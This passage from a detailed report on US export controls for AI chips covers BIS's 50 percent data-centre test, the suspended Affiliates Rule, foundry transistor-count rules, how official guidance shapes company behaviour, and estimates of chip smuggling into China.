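Sellers must also ask what share of the data centre each restricted company uses. BIS now says that the 2023 control on sales "for" a restricted company covers any data centre where such a company is the main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the computing power. Suppose a site has 500 H100s and rents 300 to a Chinese firm. The rental comes to about 4.7 million TPP, well below the 12 million threshold, but it is 60 percent of the site. On BIS's reading, the seller needs a licence under the 2023 control and would usually face a presumption of denial. A much larger rental would get case-by-case review if it took up less than half of a bigger site. Morrison Foerster call BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", but a seller that ignores the 50 percent test risks breaking the rules if BIS is right.

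### What the seller has to send

A seller that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about later changes of use. According to National Law Review, the notice must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's know-your-customer guidance. A recipient that takes on new tenants then can't easily claim it didn't know it had to check them.

The exemption for American-owned companies in Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries added in November 2026 depends on a monthly report under section 743.10. Each report has to give:

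- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents;
- the final destination and any additional end users;
- the product's name, stock number and TPP, and its ECCN down to the paragraph (3A090.a, for example);
- the quantity and the transaction date.

The deadline is the first business day of the following month. For sales between 19 and 30 November 2026, that was 1 December, so companies had less than two weeks to set up a system. For a sale on 31 December, the deadline is 4 January because of the New Year holiday and the weekend. A seller that misses the deadline may have shipped without a required licence.

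### Companies that listed parties own

The Entity List applies to companies by name, so a listed firm could set up a subsidiary under another name and buy through it. BIS tried to close this gap in September 2025 with *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), often called the Affiliates Rule. It automatically extends the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed parties.

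Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the rule counts shares held by owners on the Entity List, on BIS's list of military end users, or under certain Treasury sanctions. The rule adds these shares together, so a cloud provider is covered if one listed company owns 30 percent of it and another owns 20 percent.

Indirect ownership counts too. In a notice suspending the rule, BIS (2025) explains that a company restricted only because of its owners also counts as a restricted owner. If a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company, and the holding company owns half of a data centre operator, the operator is covered. A seller who multiplied the shares would find only a 30 percent interest and wrongly conclude that the operator is not covered.

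None of this was in force in early December 2026. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of the truce with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, and the rule will take effect again the next day unless BIS acts. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the broader truce runs to the same date and BIS has not said whether it will change the rule.

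BIS's notice appears to suspend sellers' duty to ask about listed owners under a warning sign called Red Flag 29. The Affiliates Rule added that red flag to part 732 of the EAR, and the notice suspends the rule's changes to that part. Crowell & Moring think the "affirmative duty" continues, but the notice is better evidence of what the law requires. Asking is still sensible, because a listed majority owner would be a reason for suspicion under the general guidance, and a server ordered now may not ship until after 10 January.

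The Affiliates Rule would change less for covered chips than for ordinary goods, because a company whose ultimate parent is a listed Chinese firm is already a restricted company. The rule would mostly add companies whose listed owners are outside the D:5 countries and Macau, and joint ventures whose ultimate parent is unclear.

### A file for one order in Johor

Suppose an American server maker gets an order from a data centre operator in Johor for 40 servers, each with eight B300 chips. The 320 chips total 17.3 million TPP, and the site will have no other chips. The operator plans to rent 30 of the servers to a company registered in Singapore and the other ten to Malaysian banks. The Singapore company's only shareholder is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands.

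BIS does not prescribe a set of documents. Legal 500 suggests asking who the contractual customer is, who ultimately benefits from the computing, and whether an intermediary is supplying a restricted company. A careful seller might try to answer these questions with the following:

| Document | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's registration and ownership chart | The operator's ultimate parent is Malaysian | Who will use the servers |
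| Electricity contract, cooling specification and floor plan | The site can power and cool 40 servers, which need about 560 kilowatts | Whether the servers will stay there |
| Operator's customer list and its checks on each customer | The tenant will have 240 chips, or about 13 million TPP | Whether the checks were thorough |
| Tenant's entry in the Singapore company register | The tenant exists and has named directors and a registered shareholder | Who owns the holding company |
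| Tenant's audited accounts, full ownership chart and shareholder agreement | The ultimate parent, and who can appoint the directors | Informal control |
| Rental contract and a signed statement of use | Whether the tenant may resell the computing power or train models for others | Whether it will keep its word |

The first document already shows that the seller needs a licence. The operator is Malaysian, so the exemption for American companies does not apply, even if the tenant is harmless. The seller should also screen the companies, their directors and their owners against the US government's lists of restricted parties.

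What else the seller has to address in the application depends on the rest of the file. If the accounts and ownership chart show that the tenant belongs to a family in Singapore, and the contract doesn't allow the tenant to resell, the seller can apply for the Malaysian licence and attach the file.

If the tenant's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, the rental is over the 12 million TPP threshold. The tenant would also have 75 percent of the site, so BIS's 50 percent test applies and the seller should expect a refusal. The operator could cut the tenant to 20 servers, which is 8.6 million TPP and exactly half of the site. Neither test would then require a licence, as long as the operator has no linked sites or other restricted customers. The seller would still need the Malaysian licence, and BIS could consider the Shenzhen tenant when deciding.

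A tenant is harder to classify if a Shenzhen shareholder owns 30 percent of it but appoints most of its directors. The tenant may have no parent in the ordinary sense, but Holland & Knight reads Note 3 as covering control as well as ownership, which would make the tenant a restricted company. The safest course is to assume that it is restricted and say so in the application.

If the operator instead replies that the tenant's ownership is confidential, the seller should stop, because BIS would presume the seller knew of a restricted use. The seller could ask for an independent lawyer's report on the ownership, or ask the operator to replace the tenant. It could also apply for a licence and state what it could not find out, though BIS has little reason to approve this. It should not ship the ten servers for the banks first, because they also need a licence and the operator could later give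 them to the tenant.

If an American company owned the operator, shipping to Malaysia would not in itself require a licence, and whether the order needed one would depend on who owned the tenant. A seller satisfied with the file could ship, give the operator the notice about later changes of use, and report the sale by the first business day of the next month. The EAR generally require companies to keep such records for five years. The file describes the tenant only at the time of the sale and can't show where the servers are a year later, which is one reason Congress is considering location checks on chips.

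### Why foundries could not rely on their customers

A foundry makes chips from other companies' designs and may have to rely on what the designer says about their performance, whereas a server maker knows which chip it is using, such as an H100.

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor made by TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of US controls. The processor reportedly matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and 15 other companies in China and Singapore to the Entity List.

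BIS had already tried to help foundries spot such orders with a red flag in October 2023, which required them to investigate any product that combined more than 50 billion transistors with high-bandwidth memory. In its January 2025 rule, BIS (2025) acknowledged that this was not enough, because a chip with fewer transistors could still meet the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could also order a chip just under the limit from a foundry and have an OSAT, a contractor that packages and tests chips, combine it with other parts into a more powerful product. Contracts might forbid the foundry to analyse the design, and even a foundry that could read the design file might struggle to work out the chip's performance.

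BIS therefore switched to the manufacturing process and the number of transistors, which are easier to verify. The foundry knows the process and can work out the number of transistors with the packager.

### The presumption and the ways around it

Since January 2025, foundries and packagers have had to presume that logic chips made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process fall under 3A090.a and are for data centres. These chips include the processors in recent phones as well as AI chips. BIS provided several ways to overcome the presumption.

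An approved designer is a company that US agencies have vetted and BIS has put on a published list. The original list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, MediaTek and Infineon. Other designers can apply by sending BIS details of their ownership and record-keeping. An interagency committee considers their compliance history and the export controls of their home country. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau are ineligible.

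An authorised designer has not been through that process, but it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in groups A:1 or A:5, which are mostly US allies and partners. Neither it nor its ultimate parent can be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer also agrees to give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry passes to BIS.

BIS meant authorised status to be temporary for designers of the most powerful chips. Under the January 2025 text, a designer that wanted this status after 13 April 2026 also had to apply for approved status, and would lose authorised status 180 days after applying. A company that applied on 14 April would have had until 11 October to win approval. A foundry therefore needs to check the application date as well as the designer's address.

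The remaining options depend on the chip rather than the designer. A foundry could confirm that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors if it packaged the chip itself outside the D:5 countries and Macau. An approved packager could also confirm this. BIS named 24 such packagers in 2025, including Amkor, ASE and Samsung. It also set higher limits in later years for products without high-bandwidth memory. For comparison, an H100 has 80 billion transistors and the main processor in the iPhone 15 Pro has 19 billion.

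The foundry estimates the transistor count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process fits in a square millimetre, so the estimate doesn't depend on the designer's own figure. At 100 million per square millimetre, a 250-square-millimetre chip has about 25 billion transistors and passes, but a package containing two of these chips has about 50 billion and fails. BIS therefore wanted the confirmation to come from a trusted packager, which can see what goes into the final product.

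Foundries also report to BIS every quarter on the controlled chips they make for authorised designers. Each report includes the designer's contact details, the products and quantities sold, and a vetting form. The form covers whether there is reason to doubt that the designer is a genuine business, whether it appears on a US restricted-party list, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. An unresolved "yes" to any question on the form is a red flag. BIS put this duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, while many more companies design them.

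If these rules had existed earlier, TSMC would have found it much harder to treat Sophgo's order as uncontrolled. Sophgo, as a Chinese company, could not have been an approved or authorised designer, and its chip would have needed a transistor count under the limit to be treated as uncontrolled.

### The routes BIS closed in November 2026

The November 2026 rule removed both transistor-count options for some designers. According to National Law Review, it affects designers that are located, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in group D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The foundry now generally needs such a designer to be approved or authorised, however small the chip.

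| Way to overcome the presumption | Who can still use it |
|---|---|
| Approved designer | Designers on BIS's list |
| Authorised designer | Designers with headquarters in Taiwan, A:1 or A:5 that meet the other conditions |
| Foundry confirms the transistor count | Designers outside the affected countries |
| Approved packager confirms the transistor count | Designers outside the affected countries |

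A customer's location and ownership count separately. National Law Review advises foundries to recheck both for all their design customers, since a designer in Kuala Lumpur with a German parent could lose the transistor-count options because of its location.

Taken literally, the change would require a foundry to presume that even a Chinese designer's phone processor was a controlled data-centre chip and to apply for a licence to deliver it, because Chinese designers cannot be approved or authorised. BIS says it wants oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere, which is consistent with this reading.

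BIS also amended section 744.23 to require a foundry or packager to get a licence before delivering chips that do fall under 3A090.a, whatever the destination, if their designer is neither approved nor authorised. TSMC can no longer send a powerful AI processor designed by an Israeli start-up with neither status to a customer in Germany without a licence, though it can send an equivalent chip designed by an approved American company.

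Holland & Knight highlights Israel, whose chip designers cannot be authorised because the country is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5. The firm expects immediate disruption for those that BIS has not already approved. Nvidia and Intel design chips in Israel but are approved designers, so the rule should mainly affect independent Israeli firms. In January 2025 BIS assured companies that a failed application for approval would not create a new licence requirement, but an Israeli designer of 3A090.a chips now faces one unless its application succeeds.

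The effect on Israeli designers of smaller chips is less clear. National Law Review's description implies that they have lost the transistor-count options too, because Israel is in group D:4. But BIS's summary of the rule describes the affected designers as those in places that need a licence for AI chips, and Israel is exempt from that requirement because it is also in group A:6. Foundries with Israeli customers should check the text of Note 1 and may want to ask BIS which reading is right.

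The change also affects companies on BIS's approved list. South Korean packagers such as Nepes and SFA Semicon are on it, but their confirmation no longer helps a designer in Singapore or Malaysia. A Korean-language report by 이 (2026), *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, describes concern that this will hurt these packagers and Samsung's foundry business. According to the report, the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries.

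The public evidence for going this far is thin. Sophgo's case shows the danger of trusting a designer's description of a chip, but Sophgo was based in China, so the case provides little evidence about designers in Israel or Brazil. The two Singapore companies that BIS listed in January 2025 are better evidence of a risk in third countries. BIS has also described persistent attempts to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, but has not said how many of those attempts involved an approved packager.

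## How do official statements change what firms are expected to do?

The regulations require companies to check customers and count transistors, so a company that ignores these duties breaks the law. Officials also tell companies what they want through guidance, press releases, speeches and private conversations. Some of these have no legal force, but companies have changed how they do business because of them, sometimes before BIS had written a rule.

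### How much force each statement has

The table ranks the channels from strongest to weakest.

| Channel | Who has to obey | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Everyone who deals in the items | Fines of up to twice the value of the sale, prosecution |
| "Is informed" notice | The company that receives it | The same, with little hope of claiming ignorance |
| Licence condition | The licence holder and others who accept it | The same, and loss of the licence |
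| Preamble or guidance | Nobody directly | A weaker defence, and perhaps a larger fine, if BIS proves a violation |
| Press release | Nobody directly | Misjudging what BIS will enforce |
| Speech or private warning | Nobody | A later rule, a refused licence or a place on the Entity List |

In April 2025, an "is informed" notice, which BIS sends to an individual company, stopped Nvidia's H20 sales. WilmerHale notes that under the November 2026 rule, BIS can either notify companies individually or extend the requirement to everyone by amending the EAR.

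Licence conditions can be stricter than the general rules. Under the H200 policy in the Federal Register (2026), for example, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. An exporter that kept shipping after learning the buyer had stopped screening would risk its licence.

Guidance changes what firms are expected to do mainly through the legal meaning of "knowledge", which includes awareness that something is highly probable. Once BIS has published a warning sign, a company that sees it can't easily claim it suspected nothing. BIS also refers to its past advice when it punishes companies. In June 2026 the German company Bosch agreed to pay BIS $36 million over shipments to Huawei. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the head of export enforcement said Bosch could have avoided the violations with the "increased vigilance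 BIS has repeatedly said it expects".

Guidance can also become law. In September 2024, BIS turned several enforcement memos from 2022 to 2024 into regulations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Promulgates Enforcement And Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies Of Critical Importance*. A company that finds a significant violation and deliberately doesn't report it now faces a higher penalty if BIS discovers the violation.

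Ignoring a speech or a private warning is not an offence, but the officials who give the warnings may also decide on licences and Entity List additions. In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for acting against US interests, even if they have broken no rule.

### What "for an entity" means

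BIS bases its 50 percent test for a data centre's main remote user on the words "for an entity" in the 2023 licence requirement for restricted companies. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, quoted by Holland & Knight, BIS says this control "is not, and has never been" limited to deliveries to such companies, and that it also covers sales on their behalf. BIS tells companies that have violated the requirement to disclose the violation.

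This could affect some large past deals. ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report from December 2025, describes a data centre near Osaka with a single customer, reportedly Tencent. The Japanese company Datasection owned the site's Nvidia B200 chips. On BIS's reading, a supplier that knew about Tencent's role would have needed a licence to deliver the chips.

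BIS has a serious argument. "For" is broader than "to", and people often buy things for someone else without handing them over. The 2023 control was meant to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through data centres abroad. If a Chinese company can't equip a site in Osaka through a subsidiary, it would make little sense to let a Japanese company equip the same site for the Chinese company's exclusive use. The 50 percent test also excludes most ordinary cloud services.

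BIS can reconcile this with its earlier advice that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. It could treat shipping a chip abroad for a Chinese tenant as an export even though renting out the chip is not one. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that BIS's opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 dealt with particular facts and with the duties of cloud providers. In the 2009 opinion, for instance, BIS concluded that a provider is not the exporter when a customer exports data produced on the provider's computers. That conclusion leaves open whether someone who ships chips to the provider needs a licence.

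Companies also had some warning. In May 2025, BIS published red flags that include a cloud provider that cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. This gave sellers reason to ask who would use the chips.

BIS's own conduct is the best evidence that the largest cloud rentals do not already need a licence. When it issued the 2023 rule, it asked for comments on possible controls on cloud computing, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought those rentals were already covered. Akin's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* notes that BIS's later corrections to the 2023 rules did not address whether it might impose further controls on such services. BIS's May 2025 policy statement listed the situations in which supplying a cloud provider might need a licence, but it relied on controls for weapons and military intelligence and did not mention section 744.23.

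Datasection's account also counts against the claim that the control has always had this meaning. The company said in 2025 that the Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved its use of the chips. It is unclear what they approved, or whether Commerce knew who the customer was.

The 2023 wording that Holland & Knight quotes contains no percentage, so a company reading it then could not have known that the line was at 50 percent. National Law Review calls BIS's position retroactive and says many companies thought they could lawfully rent chips to Chinese customers. BIS's reading is more convincing for a site built for one Chinese tenant than for a site near the 50 percent line.

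### Does BIS have the authority?

Separately, Congress may not have given BIS power over rentals, a question that also affects the new section 744.24. WilmerHale says the rule appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide, as well as the export of chips. It also notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because BIS thought it needed more power. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the bill, said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access.

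The government can respond that the Export Control Reform Act already covers in-country transfers, which under BIS's definition include giving installed chips to a new Chinese tenant.

BIS's support for the bill does not prove that it lacked this power. Latham & Watkins says the bill would cover remote access to any item under US export jurisdiction, including chips inside the United States. BIS could want that much broader power and still believe it could already control chips abroad. The bill's supporters have also described it differently. McCormick said BIS had no authority, while John Moolenaar said the bill "makes it clear" that export control law covers cloud computing, which could mean he thought the law already did.

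The government's position is strongest when a company ships new chips to a data centre that it knows will serve restricted companies. That shipment is an export or reexport with a specified end use, which BIS has long controlled. The government's position is weaker when a foreign operator that already owns the chips only signs a new rental contract. No court seems to have ruled on either situation.

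A company that is unsure whether a past sale needed a licence has to decide whether to disclose it before a court settles the question. If it discloses the sale, it may give BIS the facts for a case that BIS might have lost. If it stays silent and BIS turns out to be right, its silence could increase the fine. It could reduce that risk by getting a written legal opinion and recording why it thought no licence was needed, though this would not guarantee a lower fine.

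### The rule that BIS did not enforce

For the 18 months that the AI Diffusion Rule remained unenforced in the regulations, they included a worldwide licence requirement, but according to BIS's May 2025 press release, companies could ignore most of it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines that release in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). GAO found two versions of the release. Commerce "announced" a rescission in one and "initiated" one in the other. Commerce argued that it had only begun the process of rescinding the rule and had told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

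GAO agreed that the rescission was unfinished. But it decided that the policy of not enforcing the rule was final and was itself a rule, because the policy suspended licensing and reporting duties for every company. By law, Commerce should have sent the policy to Congress before it took effect.

Lawyers disagreed about what this meant for exporters. Pillsbury wrote that the AI Diffusion Rule remained in force "without a legally valid action to exempt compliance". Baker McKenzie, in *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought GAO's finding changed nothing for exporters that followed the earlier rules. Its view was more useful in practice, because GAO does not enforce export controls. But BIS had only promised not to enforce the rule, so a company that shipped 3,000 B300s to Poland in June 2026 had no licence to show if BIS later decided to enforce it.

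BIS nearly ended the uncertainty earlier with a final rule that it had said would rescind and replace parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

The confusion was most serious for sales to restricted companies outside China. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May, confirmed that these sales had needed a licence throughout. Mondaq advises companies that had treated non-enforcement as a broader relaxation to reassess their recent deals.

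It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies bought in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* reports a claim of hundreds of thousands, while NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* says the number is unknown. *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, points to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia. Non-Chinese data centres also placed orders there, so the surge shows only that large sales to Chinese subsidiaries were possible. FDD also criticises the administration for replacing a binding rule with guidance.

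Sellers that misunderstood the licence requirement may have a weaker defence than they expected. BIS had promised not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, but its May guidance left the requirement for the stronger chips in section 742.6, where that rule had put it. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that under that section a company can be liable even if it did not know that its customer had a Chinese parent. Under the original 2023 provision, BIS would have had to show knowledge.

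BIS gave data centres more protection, saying that "bona fide operators" did not have to stop using or servicing their chips because of the guidance, "until further notice". This matters because General Prohibition 10 of the EAR forbids companies to use, service or deal in an item they know was involved in a violation. But BIS did not define a bona fide operator, and it wrote the reprieve five and a half months before publishing its 50 percent test. An operator whose main tenant is Chinese therefore cannot be sure that the reprieve covers chips that fail that test.

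### Huawei's chips and models trained for Chinese companies

On the day BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it published guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips. BIS originally said in its press release that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon replaced this with milder wording, still on its website, about "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips.

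The new wording did not change the guidance, which relies on General Prohibition 10. BIS reasons that Huawei's chips were probably designed or made with US technology without the necessary licence, so anyone who uses them may be dealing in goods produced in violation of US export rules. Crowell & Moring concluded that the guidance "amounts to prohibitions" on using, selling, financing or servicing the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. This applies to foreigners as well as Americans, and no licence exception is available.

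A Malaysian company considering Ascend chips in June 2025 therefore faced the same legal risk under either version of the press release. If it read only the milder version, it might have weighed the risk against a lower price. A lawyer who read the guidance would probably have told it not to buy the chips without BIS's permission.

The rewording came within days of trade talks between the United States and China in Geneva. The US government may have softened its public language to help win concessions from China, but the timing is only circumstantial evidence of that.

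BIS has since changed the release again. Jeffrey Kessler's statement from May 2025 now refers to "American SI technology", although the administration did not adopt the term "SI" until September 2026. The release still read "AI" when GAO quoted it in May 2026. Companies that rely on a press release should keep a dated copy.

BIS issued its policy statement on training AI models for restricted companies the same day. It covers sales to cloud providers, transfers of chips already installed abroad, and Americans who help with the training. In each case, the licence requirement it describes applies only if the party involved knows that the model is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

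The press release described the policy statement more broadly, as a warning about the consequences of using American chips for "training and inference" of Chinese models. Inference means running a finished model, which the policy statement does not mention. A cloud provider that relied on the release might have turned away a Chinese retailer that wanted to run a customer service chatbot, although the policy statement gave the provider no reason to.

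Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* advises reading "for or on behalf of" a Chinese company to include indirect arrangements. BIS adopted a similar reading in the November 2026 rule. Above 12 million TPP, it also no longer matters whether the model has a military use. A provider that judged it harmless in 2025 to train a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer may now need a licence for the same work.

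### Acting before there is a rule

In summer 2026, Nvidia reportedly began telling cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. The Financial Times reported this on 3 November, and The Standard's *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports* says Reuters could not immediately verify it. Nvidia's sales and regional teams apparently passed the condition on without putting it in writing. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure*, the condition applies worldwide but only to future deals.

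Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. It told AFP that US policy encourages every cloud company to build on American infrastructure "and to win business everywhere they can", according to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*. Nvidia thus answered a question about turning Chinese customers away by citing a policy of spreading American technology.

The reported limit is close to the 50 percent test that BIS published two weeks later. Nvidia may have known what officials were thinking, or it may have chosen a majority as an obvious dividing line. The two tests can give different results because BIS looks at one restricted company's share of a data centre, while Nvidia reportedly looks at all Chinese customers' share of a cloud company's business. The table applies both tests and the 12 million TPP threshold to three imaginary cloud companies, assuming that revenue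 is proportional to the number of chips rented.

| Cloud company | Nvidia's reported limit | BIS's 50 percent test | 12 million TPP threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site with 1,000 H100s, of which three unrelated Chinese companies rent 200 each | Fails (60% Chinese) | Passes | Passes (9.5 million) |
| Two unlinked sites with 400 and 600 H100s, where one Chinese company rents the whole smaller site | Passes (40% Chinese) | Fails at the smaller site | Passes (6.3 million) |
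| One site with 10,000 H100s, of which one Chinese company rents 2,000 | Passes (20% Chinese) | Passes | Fails (31.7 million) |

The first company would lose business that BIS's rules allow. The other two could satisfy Nvidia and still need a licence, so a cloud company can't treat its supplier's approval as proof that it complies with the law.

Nvidia cut the number of Asian companies that may buy its AI chips by more than half in 2026. The Insider's *FT*, a Russian-language report, says Nvidia tightened its checks after BIS's May guidance. That guidance only confirmed an existing duty, but Nvidia seems to have treated it as a sign that BIS would now enforce that duty.

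Oracle also acted before there was a rule, cancelling its lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials objected. The chips were to be housed in several Southeast Asian data centres, according to Infobae's *Oracle canceló un contrato de USD 7.000 millones con una firma china* (2026). The contract was worth about $7 billion, of which Tencent was to pay roughly $2.1 billion in advance. The Financial Times reported the cancellation on 4 November.

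Infobae and The Insider say that such rentals did not break the rules at the time, though BIS has since disputed this for sites where a restricted company is the main user. The new rule came out 12 days after the report, and Oracle would almost certainly have needed a licence under it. By cancelling, Oracle avoided having to suspend a much larger service later.

American pressure may not have been the only reason for the cancellation. Senior officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had also visited the company and asked it to support Chinese chips. Infobae reports that ByteDance and Alibaba kept large contracts with American cloud providers, and that Oracle continued to serve ByteDance from several data centres in Malaysia. A general fear of future rules should have affected those contracts too, so officials' objections to this deal probably mattered.

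### How companies respond to each aim

When officials emphasise denying China computing power, suppliers tend to refuse more business than the rules require. This often makes sense for a chipmaker, which can sell the same chips to someone else but can't easily replace the goodwill of the agency that licenses its exports. It hurts the chipmaker's customers more. A Singapore cloud provider told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough international customers outside America, and that applying Nvidia's limit strictly would "definitely hurt business", TechRadar reports.

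When officials emphasize spreading American technology, they encourage companies to assume that anything they don't mention is allowed. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, some sellers apparently stopped asking whether their customers in Southeast Asia had Chinese parent companies. National Law Review describes companies building data centres there to serve Chinese customers in ways that seemed to comply with the law, "at least as it was enforced". Those companies must now deal with BIS's view of what the law has meant since 2023.

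Bargaining over export controls makes companies reluctant to commit, because a restriction may be dropped in the next round of talks or return afterwards. Datasection kept the right to end its customer contracts if the US rules changed, and said that in the worst case it might have to stop operating for about a week while it found new customers. Nvidia has left China out of its sales forecasts while holding licences to sell there. Waiting is harder for a company that must buy chips years before it recovers their cost.

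Some duties have stayed the same regardless of what officials emphasised. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the licence requirement for restricted companies to November 2023, under President Biden, so sellers should have been checking their customers' ultimate parents since then. The TPP and density thresholds for processors also date from 2023, so a company classifying a new chip still does the same calculation.

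The trade talks have not fully determined enforcement either. In July 2025, BIS fined Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, $95 million for selling to a Chinese military university. The same month, the Financial Times reported that officials had told BIS to avoid tough measures against China. In February 2026, Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay the legal maximum of $252 million for unlicensed exports to China. Both cases concerned conduct that began years earlier, so they may show only that the talks did not stop investigations already under way.

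## What happens when controlled chips reach China anyway?

By most estimates, smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of controlled chips into China. US prosecutors have charged some suspected smugglers, but BIS has few investigators and nobody knows how much smuggling they miss. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told senators that "computers are being smuggled" into China with Nvidia's chips in them, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*.

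### How many chips get through?

In most known cases, a company outside China buys the chips, hides who will use them, and passes them on through middlemen. Everyone involved has a reason to keep quiet, so researchers rely on court papers, customs records, and journalists' interviews with dealers.

The most detailed estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which calculates the total in two ways. On the export side, Epoch added up the smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. It assumed that about a quarter of smuggling had been detected, but considered anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of dealers by what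 each might sell in a year and got about 700,000.

Combining the two, Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. Its 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Two cases, involving Super Micro servers and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of the computing power on Epoch's list, and no court has ruled on either. The estimated total depends even more on the detection rate. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 350,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2.8 million at 10 percent.

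The similar estimates are not fully independent. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated smuggling in 2024 by extrapolating from known cases. ChinaTalk projected that estimate forward, and Epoch used part of the CNAS method for its count of Chinese dealers.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling could explain the gap, but so could differences in bookkeeping, since one country may record where a server was made and the other where it went next. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, counted only cases it could document: 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and 56 chips that Chinese universities and research institutions bought.

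The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives the largest estimate, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*.

| Estimate | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Model based on known cases | 140,000 chips (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | CNAS estimate projected forward | 452,000 H100-equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
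| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | Allegations and dealer sales, adjusted and combined | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian customs records | More than $3 billion through Malaysia |
| C4ADS | 2023 to January 2026 | Documented shipments and purchases only | $15.1 million |
| SemiAnalysis | To November 2026 | Not disclosed | More than 1.5 gigawatts |

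Tom's Hardware converts the 1.5 gigawatts into 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, counting only the chips' rated power. Either number would exceed Epoch's range. But a whole server with eight H100s needs a little over 10 kilowatts, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s, which is within the range. SemiAnalysis has not explained what its power figure includes.

### How much can BIS police?

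BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them overseas, according to reporting by The Atlantic that the conservative outlet RedState relays in *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* gives a figure of 25 export control officers abroad, possibly because it includes vacant posts or officers who are not agents. Either number is small for a bureau that has to check data centres across Southeast Asia and enforce its other controls.

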